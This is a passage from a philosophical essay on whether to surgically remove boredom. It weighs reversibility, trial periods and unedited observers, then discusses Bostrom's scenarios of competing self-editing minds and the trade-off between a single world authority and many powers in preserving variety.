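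A mind made without a novelty drive has lost nothing, and it has no earlier self who would be appalled. Its makers couldn't have asked for its consent before it existed, and better technology wouldn't change that. So someone who objects to removing boredom only because people haven't agreed to it has no grounds for objecting to a galaxy filled with new minds that are content to repeat the same experiences. To object, they would have to argue that such lives would be too dull or that a future full of them would lack variety.

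### Why going back is harder

A woman who still gets bored can refuse the operation this year and have it next year. After the operation, the doctor may be able to reverse it, but she may not want him to. How likely she is to reconsider depends on what the operation changed.

| What the doctor removed or changed | What might still make her reconsider |
|---|---|
| Only the unpleasant feeling | Curiosity, or noticing that she enjoys the lake less |
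| Satiation | Curiosity, or boredom if it still arises |
| The novelty drive | Boredom, or noticing that she enjoys the lake less |
| The sameness standard | Friends who point out the repetition |
| Memory of repetitions | A diary, or friends |
| The feeling, satiation and the novelty drive together | A promise, a principle, or friends |

The last row shows why "may not want him to" is as strong as the claim should be. People go to the dentist for a check-up without craving one, and a contented woman might likewise review a large decision because she thinks people should. By definition, boredom and curiosity won't prompt a mind that lacks both, but nobody has any evidence that such a mind would never reconsider.

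If the prediction is even roughly right, the operation's popularity will be poor evidence of its merits. Suppose that each year 1% of people who can still get bored choose the operation, and 0.01% of those who have had it reverse it. In the long run, about 99% of people will live without boredom. The figure would be the same for a wonderful operation and a terrible one if both left people equally unlikely to go back.

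Reversing the change also can't give back the years spent living with it. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) makes this point about ordinary upheavals. Somebody can leave a job or even a family, but having had them will still have affected her and closed off other choices. Similarly, if the woman gets her curiosity back after 500 years at the lake, she will still be affected by having spent them there.

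### Trials, timers and observers

Waiting would give people time to learn more about the effects, but it would also prolong boredom, which Pearce expects to persist in even the best surroundings. If eight billion people waited ten years, they would live a combined 80 billion years with whatever boredom the operation would have spared them.

Suppose the operation is worth 1 unit a year to the woman if it is a good idea and costs her 4 units a year if it is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 1 in 10, and the truth comes out after ten years. Her average gain is then as follows:

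| What she does | With 1,000 years left | With 20 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Has a permanent operation now | 500 | 10 |
| Waits ten years, then has it only if it is a good idea | 891 | 9 |
| Has it now and reverses it after ten years if it was a mistake | 896 | 14 |

If the operation is permanent, she should wait if she has a long life ahead of her, but she does slightly better to go ahead if she has only 20 years left. If it can be reliably reversed, going ahead is the best choice in both cases, so a doctor who wanted to spare people boredom soon would have good reason to work on reversal first.

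These sums depend on somebody recognising the mistake after ten years, and the contented patient may not recognise it. A trial period would help. The doctor could let the operation wear off after a year and ask for the patient's decision only then, when she would remember contentment but could get bored again. He should probably give her a few months to decide, because she might agree too hastily when she first felt bored again.

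A one-year trial may be too short to show what a thousand years would do to her, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how love changes people by small steps. A single coffee or dinner together transforms nobody, but after decades a couple may share a life they could not have imagined beforehand. She could drift just as far by approving one extension of the trial at a time, since by the tenth she would already have lived through nine. She could guard against this by writing down at the start what she cared about and rereading it before approving each extension.

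A timer could automatically restore her boredom and curiosity for one year in every hundred, or 1% of her time, whether or not she wanted to reconsider. But she may want to cancel it, because she has little reason to review a life that contents her and a strong reason to avoid a year of restlessness. If the doctor lets her cancel, the timer protects her only while she is willing to keep it. If he refuses, he is enforcing the earlier woman's wishes against the later one's. Making the timer impossible to cancel therefore assumes that the earlier woman's standard has some authority, which is what the two women disagree about.

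Unedited observers have a similar difficulty. They and she would each judge whether her life is worth living by their own standards. The observers would be more useful for checking facts, such as whether the lake is silting up, whether she still asks her friends about their week, and whether she has stopped listening to the quartet. But these checks could continue only if some people stayed prone to boredom. If 1% of the remaining observers chose the operation each year, only about 37% would be left after a century unless new ones replaced them.

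### What competition would keep

Rivalry between different kinds of mind may shape the distant future more than the woman and her doctor do. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers minds that can copy and edit themselves and compete without restraint. He suggests that humour, art, games and similar pleasures may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of ability. If minds could inspect one another directly, such displays might no longer give an advantage.

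In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the most successful minds do nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In another, minds hand over one function after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left. He presents these as possibilities to guard against, not as predictions.

Exploration would probably survive such competition, at least where conditions kept changing, because minds that never looked for better methods would lose to those that did. But selection acts on feelings only through what they make minds do. If a mind can explore equally well with delight, with discomfort or with no feeling at all, selection favors none of them. This is a conceptual point, and there is no evidence to predict which kind of mind would win. Felt boredom might even last longest, if it turned out that making minds work this way took few resources.

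Endless work might also be pleasant. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how hard-working emulations, which are human minds running on computers, would feel. He warns readers not to project their own feelings onto these workers. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but a worker built for the job might not. Competition could therefore produce the happy repetition that a hedonist might welcome and Yudkowsky dreads.

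A small disadvantage in growth could decide whether the drive for novelty survives, if it lasted long enough. Suppose two groups start out equal in size. One puts all its spare output into growth and expands by 1% a year. The other spends a fifth of its spare output on unprofitable novelty and expands by 0.8% a year. After 1,000 years the second group makes up about 12% of the total, and after 3,000 years about 0.3%. The result would reverse if its unprofitable research occasionally produced something very profitable.

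### One authority or many

Bostrom argues that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination could prevent such outcomes. He calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton, which could be a democracy or a dictatorship. A singleton could change which minds prosper, for example by taxing the faster-growing group until both groups grew by 0.8%. The novelty lovers would then keep their half for as long as the tax lasted.

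The same authority could also impose one mistaken setting on everyone. It might remove all curiosity, or it might forbid anyone to remove boredom, which a hedonist would consider just as serious a mistake. Forethought counts an early event that locks in a worse future among the main obstacles to a very good one. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) lists a majority banning the highest goods as one possible problem with compromise. It compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

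Dividing power could be safer if the powers choose independently. If one authority has an even chance of choosing well, there is a 50% chance that everyone gets a bad setting. If ten powers each have the same chance and choose independently, all ten choose badly only about once in 1,000 times. They might not be independent, though, because the same competition could push them all towards the same mistake.

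Carlsmith doubts that many powers would do much to protect fragile values, although he notices that many people expect them to. If one power fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumb-tacks, a person who wants none of these is no better off than she would be under a single power. One of the powers might share her values, but if value is fragile, it would have to share them exactly. He thinks it is worth exploring whether rivals would influence one another in some healthier way, but he can't see why the result should be better by the standards of someone whose values none of them held.

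Dividing the future among several powers automatically produces some variety, but it doesn't automatically produce paperclips. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of day, replaying a single kind had 3.2% of the value of full variety under the square-root rule. If ten powers each replayed a different favourite day for a tenth of the time, the value would rise to 10%, but nobody living under any of them would have a more varied life. If just one of the ten used its share for all 1,000 kinds, that share alone would be worth about 32%.

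Having many powers could therefore help a good deal, provided that at least one kept its wish for variety and the others left it alone. Forethought warns that threats could make bargains between groups fail, and a group that cared about variety would be easy to threaten with endless replays. It would also be using part of its output for things that brought no return, so under open competition its tenth would slowly shrink.
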